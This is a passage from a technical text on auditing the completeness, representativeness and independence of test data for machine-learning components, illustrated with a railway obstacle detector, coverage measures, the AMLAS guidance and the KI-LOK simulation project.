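The last method Wiesbrock recommends is to have a computer sample scenes from the formal model and show them to future users and other stakeholders. The computer turns each abstract test case into a concrete one and draws the track, signals, stations and vehicles as simple coloured shapes. A driver who watches fifty scenes might point out that cars never wait at the level crossings, or that there are no tunnels.

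Wiesbrock found these simulations very helpful for reaching a shared understanding with users, but he gives no figures on how many omissions they revealed. Viewers will probably find it easier to spot something wrong in a scene than to notice that something is missing from every scene. Critical scenes are also rare if the computer samples them at their natural frequency. A person on a snowy night would appear in about one of every 17,000 scenes, so the auditor should request such scenes directly.

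### How much of the description do the data cover?

Once the description consists of cells, the auditor can calculate *cell coverage*, the share of cells with at least one picture. Suppose the developer has pictures of everything except snow at night. The three cells for an empty track, a person and a vehicle on a snowy night are then empty, so coverage is 15 of 18, or 83%.

*Pairwise coverage* is measured on only two properties at a time. Weather and time of day form 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of values, weather and track 3 × 3 = 9, and time of day and track 2 × 3 = 6, which makes 21 pairs. The data lack only the pair "snow, night", so they cover 20 of 21 pairs, or 95%. The pair "snow, person" counts as covered because there are pictures of people in snow during the day.

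The general form is *n-wise coverage*. The auditor takes every set of *n* properties and calculates the share of their value combinations that occurs in the data. With *n* = 1, each value only has to occur somewhere, so the data score 8 of 8 despite the missing snowy nights. With *n* = 3, the result equals cell coverage because this domain has only three properties.

None of these measures takes into account how common a cell is. For *probability-weighted coverage*, the auditor adds up the probabilities *p*(*c*) of all cells *c* that contain at least one picture:

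weighted coverage = ∑ *p*(*c*)

On the line from the earlier example, snowy nights make up 6% of the domain, so the data cover the remaining 94%. The table compares this line with two others that have different amounts of snow but the same share of it at night.

| Measure | Coastal line, snow 1% of the time | Example line, snow 10% | Mountain line, snow 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell coverage | 83% | 83% | 83% |
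| Pairwise coverage | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Probability-weighted coverage | 99.4% | 94% | 85% |

The same pictures may be almost sufficient for the coast but quite inadequate for the mountains. But weighting by probability can hide dangerous gaps. If one picture in 1,000 shows a person on the track and another shows a vehicle, a dataset of only empty tracks can reach a weighted coverage of 99.8%, even though it fills only 6 of the 18 cells and 11 of the 21 pairs. The auditor should therefore calculate weighted coverage separately for critical situations such as people on the track, for which this dataset has zero coverage.

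Pairwise coverage has a different weakness in that it can miss combinations of three or more properties. Nine well-chosen pictures are enough to cover all 21 pairs, but they could show a person on a clear night, a rainy day and a snowy night without showing one on a rainy night. Testers accept such gaps because the number of cells grows too quickly for them to collect pictures for every cell. A domain with ten properties of four values each has 1,048,576 cells but only 720 pairs. Whether a test set chosen by pairs gives a valid failure rate is a separate question. Pairwise coverage is still useful as a minimum check for gaps, since a missing pair means that a whole group of cells is empty.

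Before counting, the auditor must exclude impossible combinations, such as snow in hot weather, so that they don't count as gaps. The auditor must also decide how many pictures each remaining combination needs, because one picture of a person on a snowy night is weak evidence about others like it. The bicycle example of Picardi and colleagues requires "sufficient samples" and uses as evidence a data analysis showing that the group is not under-represented. Neither phrase gives a number, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same data.

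*Neuron coverage* is the share of units in a neural network that the test data activate beyond a set level. It measures how much of the network the tests exercise, so an auditor cannot use it to check whether the data include a particular condition, such as snow.

### Do the proportions match the stated frequencies?

A dataset can fill every cell and still contain far too many sunny days. If the description includes frequencies, the auditor can test statistically whether the data match them. Wiesbrock describes such a conformance test for training data, and it works the same way for any other dataset. The auditor draws a random sample of pictures, labels each with its cell and compares the counts with those expected from the description.

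Suppose the auditor labels 1,000 pictures by weather and light. The expected numbers come from the frequencies in the earlier example, in which snow falls mostly at night.

| Weather and light | Expected pictures | Pictures found |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 430 | 380 |
| Clear, night | 270 | 320 |
| Rain, day | 130 | 130 |
| Rain, night | 70 | 70 |
| Snow, day | 40 | 90 |
| Snow, night | 60 | 10 |

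A common choice for such counts is the chi-squared test. For each row, the auditor squares the difference between the number found, *O*, and the number expected, *E*, and divides the result by *E*. The sum over all rows is

∑ (*O* − *E*)² / *E* ≈ 119.

If the pictures came from the stated distribution, this sum would exceed 11.1 in only 5% of samples. A value of 119 is therefore strong evidence that the stated proportions are wrong. The two rows with snow account for most of the 119.

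Labelling is expensive, so Wiesbrock suggests merging cells when a rough comparison is enough. The modeller can combine light green, green and dark green into "green", or dogs and cats into "animal", and add up their probabilities. The auditor then labels the pictures only by the coarser classes.

Merging cells hides errors within the merged class. An auditor who labels the 1,000 pictures only by weather will count 700 clear, 200 rainy and 100 snowy ones, exactly as expected. Labelling them only by light will give 600 taken by day and 400 at night, also exactly as expected. Both comparisons give a sum of zero, although five-sixths of the snowy nights are missing. It is therefore safer to merge only cells where the detector is likely to fail equally often.

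Sample size also affects the result. Among 1,000 pictures, the auditor should expect only 0.06 pictures of a person on a snowy night, so finding none proves nothing. With 200,000 pictures, the test will flag even harmless differences, such as 61% daytime pictures instead of 60%. The auditor has to look at the size of a deviation as well as its statistical significance.

If the test reveals a mismatch, the remedy depends on the purpose of the data. In a verification dataset, the auditor can correct wrong proportions by weighting the results, but an empty cell has no results to weight, so coverage comes first. Wiesbrock wants training data to be balanced as well, while Nessler and colleagues reject such requirements.

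A match between the described frequencies and the data is convincing only if the frequencies come from an independent source. Wiesbrock points out that an analyst can also reconstruct a probabilistic model from labelled training data. This gives customers and auditors a readable picture of what the data contain. But if the developer presents the reconstructed frequencies as a description of the domain, the same data will match them automatically.

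### What happened when researchers tried such methods?

In these examples, every picture is already labelled by weather, light and obstacle, but real datasets often lack such labels. Between 2022 and 2024, Airbus Protect, the French test laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the MLEAP project for EASA. They looked for methods that could help applicants in aviation show that their data are complete and representative.

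In the executive summary of the final *MLEAP* report (May 2024), Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identify more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and sort them into technical requirements, development processes and other aspects of data quality. They used these factors to organise more than 80 references and select methods to try. They tested the methods first on small practice datasets, then on larger ones that the experimenters knew well. They then applied the most promising methods to the project's aviation tasks, which were transcribing air traffic control speech, detecting damage on aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions.

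Most of the methods did not directly target completeness or representativeness, so it was hard to obtain a clear figure for either. None could isolate even a subset of the influence factors, which an ideal method would measure separately. Galibert and colleagues obtained results for tables of numbers and for images, but their experiments with speech data yielded nothing helpful. They still call the findings encouraging because they had to dismiss few methods outright. They conclude that no single tool is enough and that experts must interpret the output.

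An auditor therefore cannot rely on a program to score the completeness of a folder of unlabelled pictures. Galibert and colleagues recommend starting instead from the description of the domain, which shows in advance what the data must contain, and from the trained component's behaviour, which shows where the data need adjustment. The developer can use both while building the dataset, but before testing an independent auditor has only the description.

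EASA used the project's first findings in its guidance on machine learning and expected the final report to support its rulemaking. But when Werner and colleagues wrote, regulators had not yet issued guidelines on tools and methods, so applicants had to choose a method and justify it themselves.

One way to present such a justification is an *assurance case*, a structured argument that safety engineers use to support a claim about a system. The engineer breaks the claim down into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. In *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) present pyAC, their tool for writing these arguments in the programming environment that data scientists already use. They derive three claims about test data: that nobody saw it during development, that its inputs are representative of the intended application scope, and that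 its labels are correct.

In the worked example, an algorithm flags pictures of traffic signs whose labels are probably wrong, and a person checks the labels and corrects any errors. The tool records the method, the data version and the conclusion, so an outside assessor can follow and repeat the steps. Wrong labels also distort coverage, because a daytime picture labelled "night" is counted in the wrong cell.

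Three of the paper's authors work at TRUMPF, a German machine tool maker, but the paper doesn't report a trial on the company's data. It also doesn't demonstrate the claim about representativeness, which is harder to support than the one about labels. The example shows that data scientists can document a check in this form, but not that the form helps them find gaps. The form's main benefit for completeness is that claims without evidence remain visible in the argument, so an assessor can ask about them.

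### Does the documentation answer every question?

An auditor who did not collect the data must rely on the accompanying documents for much of this information. If the pictures have no dates and the documents don't state the recording period, the auditor can't tell whether the developer recorded in winter. Several studies have measured how often such information is missing from published datasets.

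In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) examined the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories. They recorded whether each page contained each item on a list of information, and averaged the results to score each dataset. Very few datasets scored above 50%. The pages usually described the content of the data and their previous uses, but only 19 gave the period of collection and only two named uses for which the dataset was unsuitable. The researchers first presented this work at a conference in 2023, so some pages may have improved since.

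The repository strongly influenced what was documented. Every page from OpenML contained information about missing values, while none from Hugging Face did. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to the repositories' forms, since dataset creators mostly supply information that has a field on the form. A railway or regulator could therefore require suppliers to fill in a form with fields for season, type of line and camera.

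Research papers contain more detail than download pages, but have similar gaps. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) compared 602 papers about datasets with the 30 fields of Croissant, a standard format for machine-readable dataset descriptions. On average, the papers documented 19.2 fields, or 64%. Almost all of them gave the dataset's name, creators and a description, while fewer than a quarter stated the period of collection or explained which data were missing. These figures are approximate because a language model filled in the records for 500 of the papers and nobody checked them. For the 102 papers whose records people checked, the average was 21.7 fields.

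More than 90% of the papers discussed the limitations of the data. Many datasets are also published with a structured summary called a data card. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), a paper on generating such documentation automatically, reports that these cards, by contrast, cover technical details much more fully than limitations, privacy and legal matters. An auditor should therefore read the original paper as well as the card.

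A completeness check can show that a field has been filled in, but not that its content is true. In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) turned a framework of 143 indicators into questions and used them to check the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices. One question is whether the documents mention that the people recorded gave their consent. The possible answers are "not applicable", "no", "yes" and "yes with evidence or justification". A sample of the message that participants received would count as evidence. Hutiri and colleagues stress that even the last answer concerns only the documents, and that an auditor must still judge whether the participants were really free to refuse.

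Good documentation of a whole collection can also hide a poor part of it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) gives the example of XTREMESPEECH, a collection of texts from four countries with otherwise exemplary documentation. Agreement between annotators on the Kenyan part had a kappa of only 0.13. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The Kenyan labels are therefore unreliable, which a description of the whole collection would not reveal.

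The same can happen with railway pictures. If two annotators agree on 99% of the daytime pictures and 89% of the night pictures, and 60% of the pictures show daytime, a document could truthfully report 95% agreement overall. The auditor needs the figures for each important condition, and preferably for each cell.

### Can a program check the documentation?

Checking 30 fields by hand takes time, so Arda and colleagues tested whether language models could extract the information from papers. They compared the output of 24 systems with answers that people had checked. The best of the ranked systems, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.709 out of 1. The score combines strict rules for short entries with partial credit for longer ones, so it is not the share of correct fields.

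The model did best when it read the whole paper and filled in all the fields at once. It then left empty only 2.4% of the documented fields on topics such as collection and annotation. When the researchers divided the work into several steps, it left between 10.9% and 14.8% empty. An auditor who relied on such a system would mistake these empty fields for missing documentation and report gaps that do not exist.

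The opposite error, an invented entry, is more dangerous because it could hide a real gap, but it seems to be less common. Before the main comparison, human annotators reviewed entries written by an older model and found fault in 16.6% of their ratings. Of these faults, 43% were incomplete answers, 19.5% were answers in the wrong field, and 9.7% were inventions.

Newer models may do better, but some of the questions are ambiguous. All the annotators agreed on only 61.5% of the entries. For example, they could not settle whether a dataset's "publisher" was the website that hosts it, the venue of the paper or the authors' institution. Another language model graded the longer answers, and when its grade differed from the human raters' grade, it was usually higher. These results support using a program to draft the entries, each with a quotation from the source, for the auditor to check, but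 not to decide automatically whether a dataset's documentation is complete.

### What happens to a factor that nobody named?

All the coverage measures depend on the description. Jöckel and colleagues give the example of a component that recognises traffic signs. If the experts do not think of signs covered in snow, the test data may contain none, and the testers will not see the gap as an empty cell.

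In the railway example, coverage figures can be misleading if the data description leaves out low sun. Suppose the data fill all 18 cells in exactly the right proportions, but the developer never recorded with a low sun in front of the camera. Cell coverage, pairwise coverage and weighted coverage are all 100%, and the data pass the conformance test. If the modeller then splits each of the three clear-day cells by whether the sun is low and ahead of the train, there are 21 cells, and the data fill only 18 of them. Cell coverage falls to 86%, although the images are the same.

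A developer can raise a dataset's coverage figure by describing the domain less precisely. An auditor must therefore compare the lists of properties behind two coverage figures before comparing the figures, because 86% coverage of a careful description may be better than 100% coverage of a crude one. No calculation can show how many properties are missing from a list. The detector's mistakes on randomly collected pictures could reveal a missing property, but only after testing has begun.

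## How is a verification dataset built and kept independent of the developer?

A test can reveal a gap in the developer's collection, such as a lack of pictures with a low sun, only if the test pictures come from outside that collection. Someone has to record, find or generate these pictures, label them and keep them away from the people who train the detector.

### Why a held-back slice is not enough

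Developers usually split one data collection at random, train the component on most of it and check it on the rest. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) point out that this check cannot detect errors caused by unbalanced or insufficient training data, because the held-out data has the same gaps as the whole collection.

Video creates a further problem because a camera that takes ten pictures a second produces consecutive pictures that look almost the same. The developer in our example has 220,000 pictures and holds back 20,000, or one in eleven. If the 220,000 are consecutive frames and the developer picks the test pictures at random, more than 99% of them will have the frame just before or just after in the training data. The check then mostly measures how well the detector performs on scenes from its training data. Holding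 back whole journeys would solve this problem, but the test set would still lack pictures with sun.

A test by outside researchers can give a much worse result than the developer reported. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital software, sells a component that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patient records. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often it gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the component missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

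The researchers and Epic defined sepsis differently, so part of the drop may come from the labels rather than the patients. This is a common problem with outside tests, which often change both the data and the definition of a correct answer.

### Three datasets and who may see them

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed public instructions for keeping test data separate. It divides the assurance of a machine learning component into six stages, from defining the component's role in the larger system to installing it there. Each stage adds evidence to a safety case, which is an assurance case for a system's safety. The third stage produces three datasets.

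| Dataset | Purpose | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | to train and tune the component | the development team |
| Internal test data | to check candidate versions and choose one for release | the development team, but not for creating a candidate |
| Verification data | to judge the version that the development team considers ready for release | the verification team only |

Internal test data lose some of their value with use. In one example from the guidance, a team finds that its component fails more often on pictures with bright sunlight, so it collects more of them. This is sensible development, but the internal test has now influenced the design of the next candidate. The team also picks the best of many candidates by their internal results, so the winner's score is probably partly due to luck.

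Hawkins and colleagues want the verification team to look for realistic ways to make the component fail, including combinations of difficult conditions that rarely occur in normal operating data. They insist on hiding the verification data from the developers because a developer can always find a version of the component that gets a particular picture right. If the detector misses a man crouching beside a signal and the developer adds that picture to the training data, the new version will probably find this man but may still miss other people who crouch.

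The verification data has to stay secret from the developer, but an auditor can study the developer's data, as the AI Act allows notified bodies to do. The auditor can then look for conditions that the data covers thinly and test those more heavily.

How independent the verification team must be depends on how critical the component is. The AMLAS guidance mentions data from different hospitals, and separate teams or organisations where the risk justifies them. A second team in the same company could therefore satisfy AMLAS. For a driverless train, a separate organisation seems the better choice, since teams in the same company share offices, managers and delivery dates.

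AMLAS also requires written records. A data generation log records the reasons for the decisions made while collecting, processing and adding to the data, and a separate document contains the results of checking the data against their requirements. The verification log lists the tests, the reasons for them and the measures that kept the data from the developers. An assessor can later use the verification log to check the claim of independence, which can't be done from the pictures alone.

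### The stop-sign detector

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies AMLAS to an imagined detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car in the United Kingdom. The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score has a maximum of 1 and accounts for missed signs, false alarms and how well the detector's boxes fit the signs. The detector must meet this requirement across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Each of these six properties has three or four levels, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

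The example team uses pictures from Germany. It removes signs that don't exist on British roads, argues that the different camera is comparable, and trains its labellers to draw each box around the whole sign even if a branch hides part of it. It finds too few pictures with heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones.

An auditor might still object that most signs in these data stand on the right-hand side of the picture, because Germans drive on the right, while in Britain they stand on the left. Removing foreign signs doesn't change this. A verification dataset recorded on British roads would reveal whether it matters, whereas internal test data from the same German recordings would not.

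For verification, the team adds pictures at the extremes of the stated ranges and pictures of combinations that human drivers or earlier automated systems found hard, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. Where it has no such pictures, it alters existing ones. It also thickens the fog step by step until the score drops below 0.90, and compares that level with the thickest fog it expects in normal operation.

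The two versions of AMLAS differ on what verification data should look like. The 2021 guidance requires all three datasets to be complete and balanced. Paterson and colleagues drop both requirements for verification data. In their view, it should be accurate and relevant but will contain too many hard cases to meet either requirement.

A dataset full of hard cases is useful for finding weaknesses, but the system's raw failure rate on it will usually be higher than in the domain. An auditor who needs the domain rate must weight the results or keep a separate random sample.

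### From an abstract test case to a labelled picture

Suppose the auditor of the obstacle detector needs pictures for the abstract test case "person lying on the track, snow, night".

The most direct way to get test images is to record them. Ordinary journeys will almost never provide a scene such as a person on a snowy track, so the auditor has to close a track, wait for snow and stage the scene with an actor or a dummy. *RailGoerl24* (2025), a dataset of real images for detecting people, is named after a rail test centre in Görlitz, eastern Germany. It lists only a few other published datasets with labelled objects recorded by front-facing sensors on mainline or urban trains.

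A staged scene can differ from the real one in ways that affect the result. A dummy may be stiffer than a person, and pictures from one test track all have the same background. Hawkins and colleagues discuss a similar problem with medical scans made by non-medical staff outside a hospital. These scans are relevant only if someone can argue that neither the setting nor the staff's experience affects them. If the recording train differs from the one that will carry the detector, the log must include an explanation of why the pictures are still valid.

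The auditor can also search existing pictures and relabel them. Researchers have published several railway datasets, and operators may have recordings from earlier projects. The auditor assigns each suitable picture to a cell and adds details the original labels omit, such as posture. This is cheap, but the original makers chose the pictures for other purposes. JAAD, a public dataset of pedestrians, shows a wide range of poses but few types of crossing, so anyone who reuses it must explain why so few types are acceptable. The developer may also have trained the system on the same public pictures.

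The auditor can also alter existing pictures, a method called metamorphic testing. ITPower Solutions, a Berlin testing company, describes it in a report for the German research project *KI-LOK*. The tester blurs pictures, changes the lighting or imitates lens faults in ways that leave the correct answer unchanged, so nobody has to label the new versions. Thirty versions of one picture provide less evidence than thirty separate pictures, because they all show the same person in the same place, and a detector that misses the original will probably miss many of the versions too. Someone must also check that the person is still visible after the change.

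The remaining method is to build the scene in a simulator and render it, which the KI-LOK project did for trains.

All recorded pictures need labels, and labellers need a rule for doubtful cases, such as whether the box drawn around a person half hidden by a signal box should cover only the visible half. Labels strongly affect the measured result. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled eye images, first by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements until they reached a decision. The same component's error rate was 30% lower, in relative terms, when measured against the second set of labels. An auditor who used only the majority vote would have counted some labelling mistakes as errors by the component.

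Software can find some of these mistakes. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a German programme for digitalising the railway, has developed automatic checks for ten typical errors in labelled sensor data and reports very high precision for eight of them. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, so it doesn't measure how many errors the software misses. To estimate that, the auditor can have an expert relabel a random sample without seeing the first labels.

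Before signing off the dataset, the auditor compares it with its requirements and records a reason for every shortfall. The auditor then freezes the dataset so that anyone can later check which pictures were used to test the component. The version of the component tested must also be the one that will run on the train. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer stores the parameters less precisely than the development computer, so the team repeats the verification on the car's hardware.

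### Rendering scenes in the KI-LOK project

One of the two case studies in the AI-LOK project (KI-LOK in German) was the detection of objects in the clearance gauge. *KI-LOK* (Großmann, Kharma and colleagues, 2024), the final report of the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes a simulator called Perception-Lab. The institute built it with the game engine Unreal Engine 5 because most existing train simulators were games unsuited to systematic testing.

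The pipeline first draws abstract test cases from the probabilistically extended ontology. A program turns each one into a text file that describes a concrete scene. The file sets the time of day and the strength of clouds, rain, snow, lightning, wind, fog and dust. It also sets the course of the track and the positions of trees, people, cars, signals and masts. The simulator builds this scene in three dimensions, sends a virtual train through it and saves the images the train's camera would record. The pipeline then feeds these images to the detector and compares the detector's output with the known contents of the scene.

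The simulator computes many effects of the weather automatically. Strong wind drives the rain sideways, thick clouds darken the ground, and water collects in puddles. A tester can put a tree on the track or a person in the snow without endangering anyone, and can produce a thousand variations with little extra effort.

The biggest saving is in labelling. The computer placed the person in the scene, so it can record which pixels belong to the person and how far away each one is. Großmann and colleagues describe these labels as exact to the pixel and guaranteed to be correct. The geometry is correct, but auditors should not always expect a system to detect everything that is labelled. In dense simulated fog, the label may record a person whom no camera or human driver could see. They need a rule for when a person counts as visible, as they do with real pictures.

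### How far can simulated pictures replace real ones?

Rendered pictures differ from photographs in textures, noise and reflections, and a detector may respond to these differences, which engineers call the domain gap. To check whether the gap spoiled the tests, Großmann and colleagues trained several networks on real pictures and ran them on synthetic ones. The networks processed the synthetic pictures successfully, which Großmann and colleagues took as confirmation of the pictures' quality.

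This is useful evidence that networks can recognise simulated objects, but it doesn't show that a detector fails equally often on simulated and real objects, which is what an auditor needs to know. Suppose rendered people stand out slightly more clearly from the snow than real people do. A detector might then find 99% of the rendered people and only 90% of the real ones, and the rendered test would understate its miss rate by a factor of ten.

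The auditor can check for such a difference wherever real pictures are available. If the detector misses 1% of people in real daytime pictures and about 1% in rendered pictures of similar scenes, the auditor has some reason to trust rendered daytime pictures. But this is only weak evidence about rendered pictures of snowy nights, for which the auditor most needs the simulator.

Hawkins and colleagues ask the team to identify how the simulation differs from reality and show that the differences don't matter for safety. The team must record the simulator's settings so that others can repeat the test. A simulator may also need its own approval process, like the one for software tools in aviation.

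KI-LOK also used generative AI to process the simulator's pictures. Such methods can make a picture look more like a photograph, but they can also move or remove small details. If the method redraws a distant person as a bush, the label becomes wrong and the simulator loses its main advantage.

Diaz, D'Amico and colleagues (2025) created SynDRA-BBox, a synthetic railway dataset for object detection, because new systems are hard to test with so few public labelled recordings. *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain* proposes a framework for the whole process of testing railway perception in simulation, since earlier work often covered only one part, such as generating test cases or synthetic data.

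Simulators can also weaken independence. KI-LOK intended its simulation to supply both training and test data. If a developer trains on images from the same simulator that the auditor uses, the detector may learn to recognize the simulator's artificial people. That would improve its test results without helping it on a real track. The auditor should then use a different simulator, or at least different models of people, vehicles and landscapes.

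### How independence gets lost

In the simplest case, a verification dataset loses its independence because it contains a picture from the training data, or the next frame of the same video. The risk is highest for public pictures, as it is for public data in language model benchmarks. A program can find exact copies and many near-copies, but only if the auditor has access to the developer's data.

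Two datasets with no images in common can still share locations or cameras. Suppose the developer recorded ordinary journeys with one camera and staged all the obstacles in front of another. The detector may learn to tell the cameras apart instead of learning to detect obstacles. If it does, it will still pass a test in which the auditor uses the same two cameras in the same way. The auditor should therefore record on other railway lines with other cameras of the specified model, and use each camera to record both obstacles and empty tracks.

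Nessler and colleagues also apply the ban on leaks into training to what the engineers who design the component know. An engineer who hears that the test contains people in yellow vests can add several hundred such pictures to the training data. The detector will get better at finding yellow vests, but the test result will no longer be good evidence of how it performs in conditions that nobody mentioned.

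Repeated testing is harder to prevent, because it leaks information even if no developer ever sees a picture. Suppose a railway rejects detectors above a certain miss rate, and a version slightly above it has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits 20 such versions, and their results vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Using new pictures for each attempt isn't enough, because every attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The auditor also has to count the attempts and retest the successful version on other pictures, where it again has only a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the pictures stay the same, the developer can also keep every change that raised the score and discard the rest, so the detector gradually adapts to those pictures even though the developer has never seen them.

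### Should certifiers use a fixed test set?

Nessler and colleagues require a fresh random sample for each test, because once sales depend on a fixed dataset, nobody can rule out that information from it will end up in training. They reject the idea that certifiers could assemble one carefully balanced dataset and use it for every product. They trace this idea to research benchmarks, where everyone uses the same data so that researchers can compare training methods. A certificate is a claim about whether a particular component is fit for use in the real world, which such benchmarks are not meant to judge.

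Fixed sets nevertheless have two advantages.

A fixed verification set makes it easier to compare detectors. Suppose detector A misses 8 of 1,000 people and detector B misses 14. Chance could easily explain the difference if they were tested on different pictures. The evidence is stronger if they were tested on the same pictures and B missed the same 8 people as A, plus 6 more. If the two were equally good, all six disagreements would favor the same detector only about 3% of the time. A fixed set also lets an auditor check whether a new version has lost an ability, and lets a court or regulator repeat a disputed test.

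The other advantage is lower cost. Staging people in the snow and labelling the pictures is expensive, but if a certifier can use the same pictures for ten products, the cost per product falls to a tenth. Nessler and colleagues accept that their method may take a lot of effort, which they consider inevitable for many applications.

The objection is strongest against a published set, which any developer can download. A certifier can reduce the risk by keeping the pictures secret, running the component on its own computers and reporting only whether it met each requirement. Even then, staff can leak details of the set, and each reported result reveals some information about it.

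A certifier can limit the damage by regularly replacing some of the pictures. If it has 10,000, it could replace 2,500 every year, so that no picture stays in use for more than four years. The 7,500 that remain would allow comparisons between one year's products and the next, and the certifier could give the retired pictures to developers. A detector that does much better on old pictures than on new ones of the same kind has probably adapted to the old ones.

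Fresh sampling gives the best protection and suits the final decision on a safety-critical component. To save money, a certifier could first use a secret fixed set to compare products and reject poor ones, then collect a fresh random sample only for those that pass.

Developers also have good reason to want to know why their component failed. The certifier can't reuse the test pictures in later tests if it hands them over, but without any feedback the developer doesn't know what to improve. The certifier can instead name the condition under which the component failed, such as people lying in snow, keep the pictures, and test the next version on new pictures of that condition.

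## Which test cases, and how many, support a claim about performance?

Wiesbrock's two testers measured accuracies of 94% and 86% for the same classifier because one used mostly cats and the other mostly dogs. With the actual proportions of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. An auditor can adjust the results to match the real proportions after the test or choose cases in those proportions from the start. Either way, the auditor needs enough cases to rule out luck.

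### Correcting the proportions afterwards

The first tester has 900 cats, of which the classifier gets 855 right, and 100 dogs, of which it gets 85 right. To reweight the result, the tester calculates the accuracy for each animal separately and multiplies it by that animal's share of the domain:

4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% ≈ 90.7%.

The second tester gets the same figure from 100 cats and 900 dogs. The method works for any number of cells, as long as the tester knows how common each one is.

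Reweighting makes the result less precise. The first tester's figure for dogs comes from only 100 pictures but counts for three-sevenths of the result. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a random sample of 1,000 pictures. A random sample of about 335 pictures would have been as precise as the reweighted 1,000. Wiesbrock therefore warns that testers must recalculate the statistical significance after reweighting.

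Weighting the results cannot make up for a cell that has no test data. Suppose cats make up 4/7 of the domain and dogs 3/7, and a tester photographs 1,000 cats and no dogs and measures 95% accuracy. The cats contribute 4/7 × 95% ≈ 54.3% to the overall accuracy. The dogs could contribute between 0% and 42.9%, so the true accuracy lies between 54.3% and 97.1%. Wiesbrock therefore requires test data for every cell that has a non-negligible probability in the domain.

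On our example line, snowy nights make up 6% of the domain. If the auditor has no pictures of people on snowy nights and the detector finds everyone in the other pictures, its true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. Merging snowy nights with snowy days would remove the empty category but not the uncertainty, because nobody has tested whether the detector fails equally often in both conditions.

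### Equal numbers or natural proportions?

A tester who selects cases by pairs or triples of properties tends to include each value of a property about equally often. Suppose the obstacle detector misses people at the following rates, and people are on the track equally often in all weather and light.

| Weather and light | Share of the domain | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 43% | 0.1% |
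| Clear, night | 27% | 0.5% |
| Rain, day | 13% | 0.3% |
| Rain, night | 7% | 1% |
| Snow, day | 4% | 1% |
| Snow, night | 6% | 4% |

The overall miss rate is 0.57%. A test set with the same number of pictures for each row would give an average of 1.15%, about twice the true rate. If the rare conditions were the easy ones, such a test set would understate the miss rate.

Wiesbrock and Großmann examined this effect in two small experiments. In the first, they tested an object detector on COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs. They wrote a simple ontology with the classes person, vehicle, outdoor and accessory, selected pictures to cover all combinations of two, three or four properties, and compared these selections with random samples of the same size. As they moved from two properties to four, the selected pictures reflected the training data less, and the results did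 not reproduce the developer's quality figures.

Their conclusion that n-wise testing will never reproduce those figures is too strong. The proportions would make no difference if the detector failed equally often in every cell. Otherwise, reweighting can recover the right figure if every cell contains pictures. Wiesbrock himself later proposed reweighting for combinatorial test sets.

In the second experiment, they used a network trained on PETA, a dataset of pedestrians with labels such as age and sex. The developer's accuracy was about 0.955. They selected test sets in five ways:

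- equal numbers for each combination of labels;
- the frequencies of single labels in PETA, without their dependencies;
- a random sample from PETA;
- frequencies of single labels that the researchers had estimated from web statistics and their own experience;
- the same estimates together with estimated dependencies, which amounts to a full probabilistically extended ontology.

*On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* (Grube, Massah and colleagues, 2024) reports on experiments with different ways of selecting test data. Selecting equal numbers gave a result clearly different from 0.955. Selecting by the frequencies of single labels came much closer, with little difference between frequencies from PETA and those from the estimates. Adding the dependencies improved the match further. The paper concludes that the statistical properties of the test data significantly influence the result.

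However, the researchers took all the test pictures from the training data, and the network would probably do worse on pictures it had not learned from. The experiment therefore shows agreement with the developer's figure but provides little evidence of accuracy on pedestrians elsewhere.

Agreement is also not always desirable. If PETA contained far too few old people and the network often failed on them, a test set with the right share of old people should give an accuracy below 0.955. The experiment supports the narrower claim that rough estimates of single frequencies can work nearly as well as exact ones, which is useful for anyone building a model of a domain.

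### Using combinations to find faults

Combinatorial testing is better suited to finding faults than to measuring how often a system fails. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, describes its basic tool, the *covering array*. A pairwise covering array is a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two conditions, and an n-wise array does the same for any n conditions. The method assumes most failures arise from the interaction of only a few conditions. If a detector fails whenever snow and darkness coincide, a pairwise set will include that combination, while a small random sample may not.

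Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much such combinations matter for models that answer questions about pictures. They took 1,500 questions and applied five kinds of change to the picture, such as blur, and five to the text, such as typing errors. Each change had four strengths, giving 20 changed pictures, 20 changed texts and 400 combinations per question. In one example, a model correctly answered "black" when either the picture was slightly blurred or the text contained small errors, but answered "brown" when both changes were made together.

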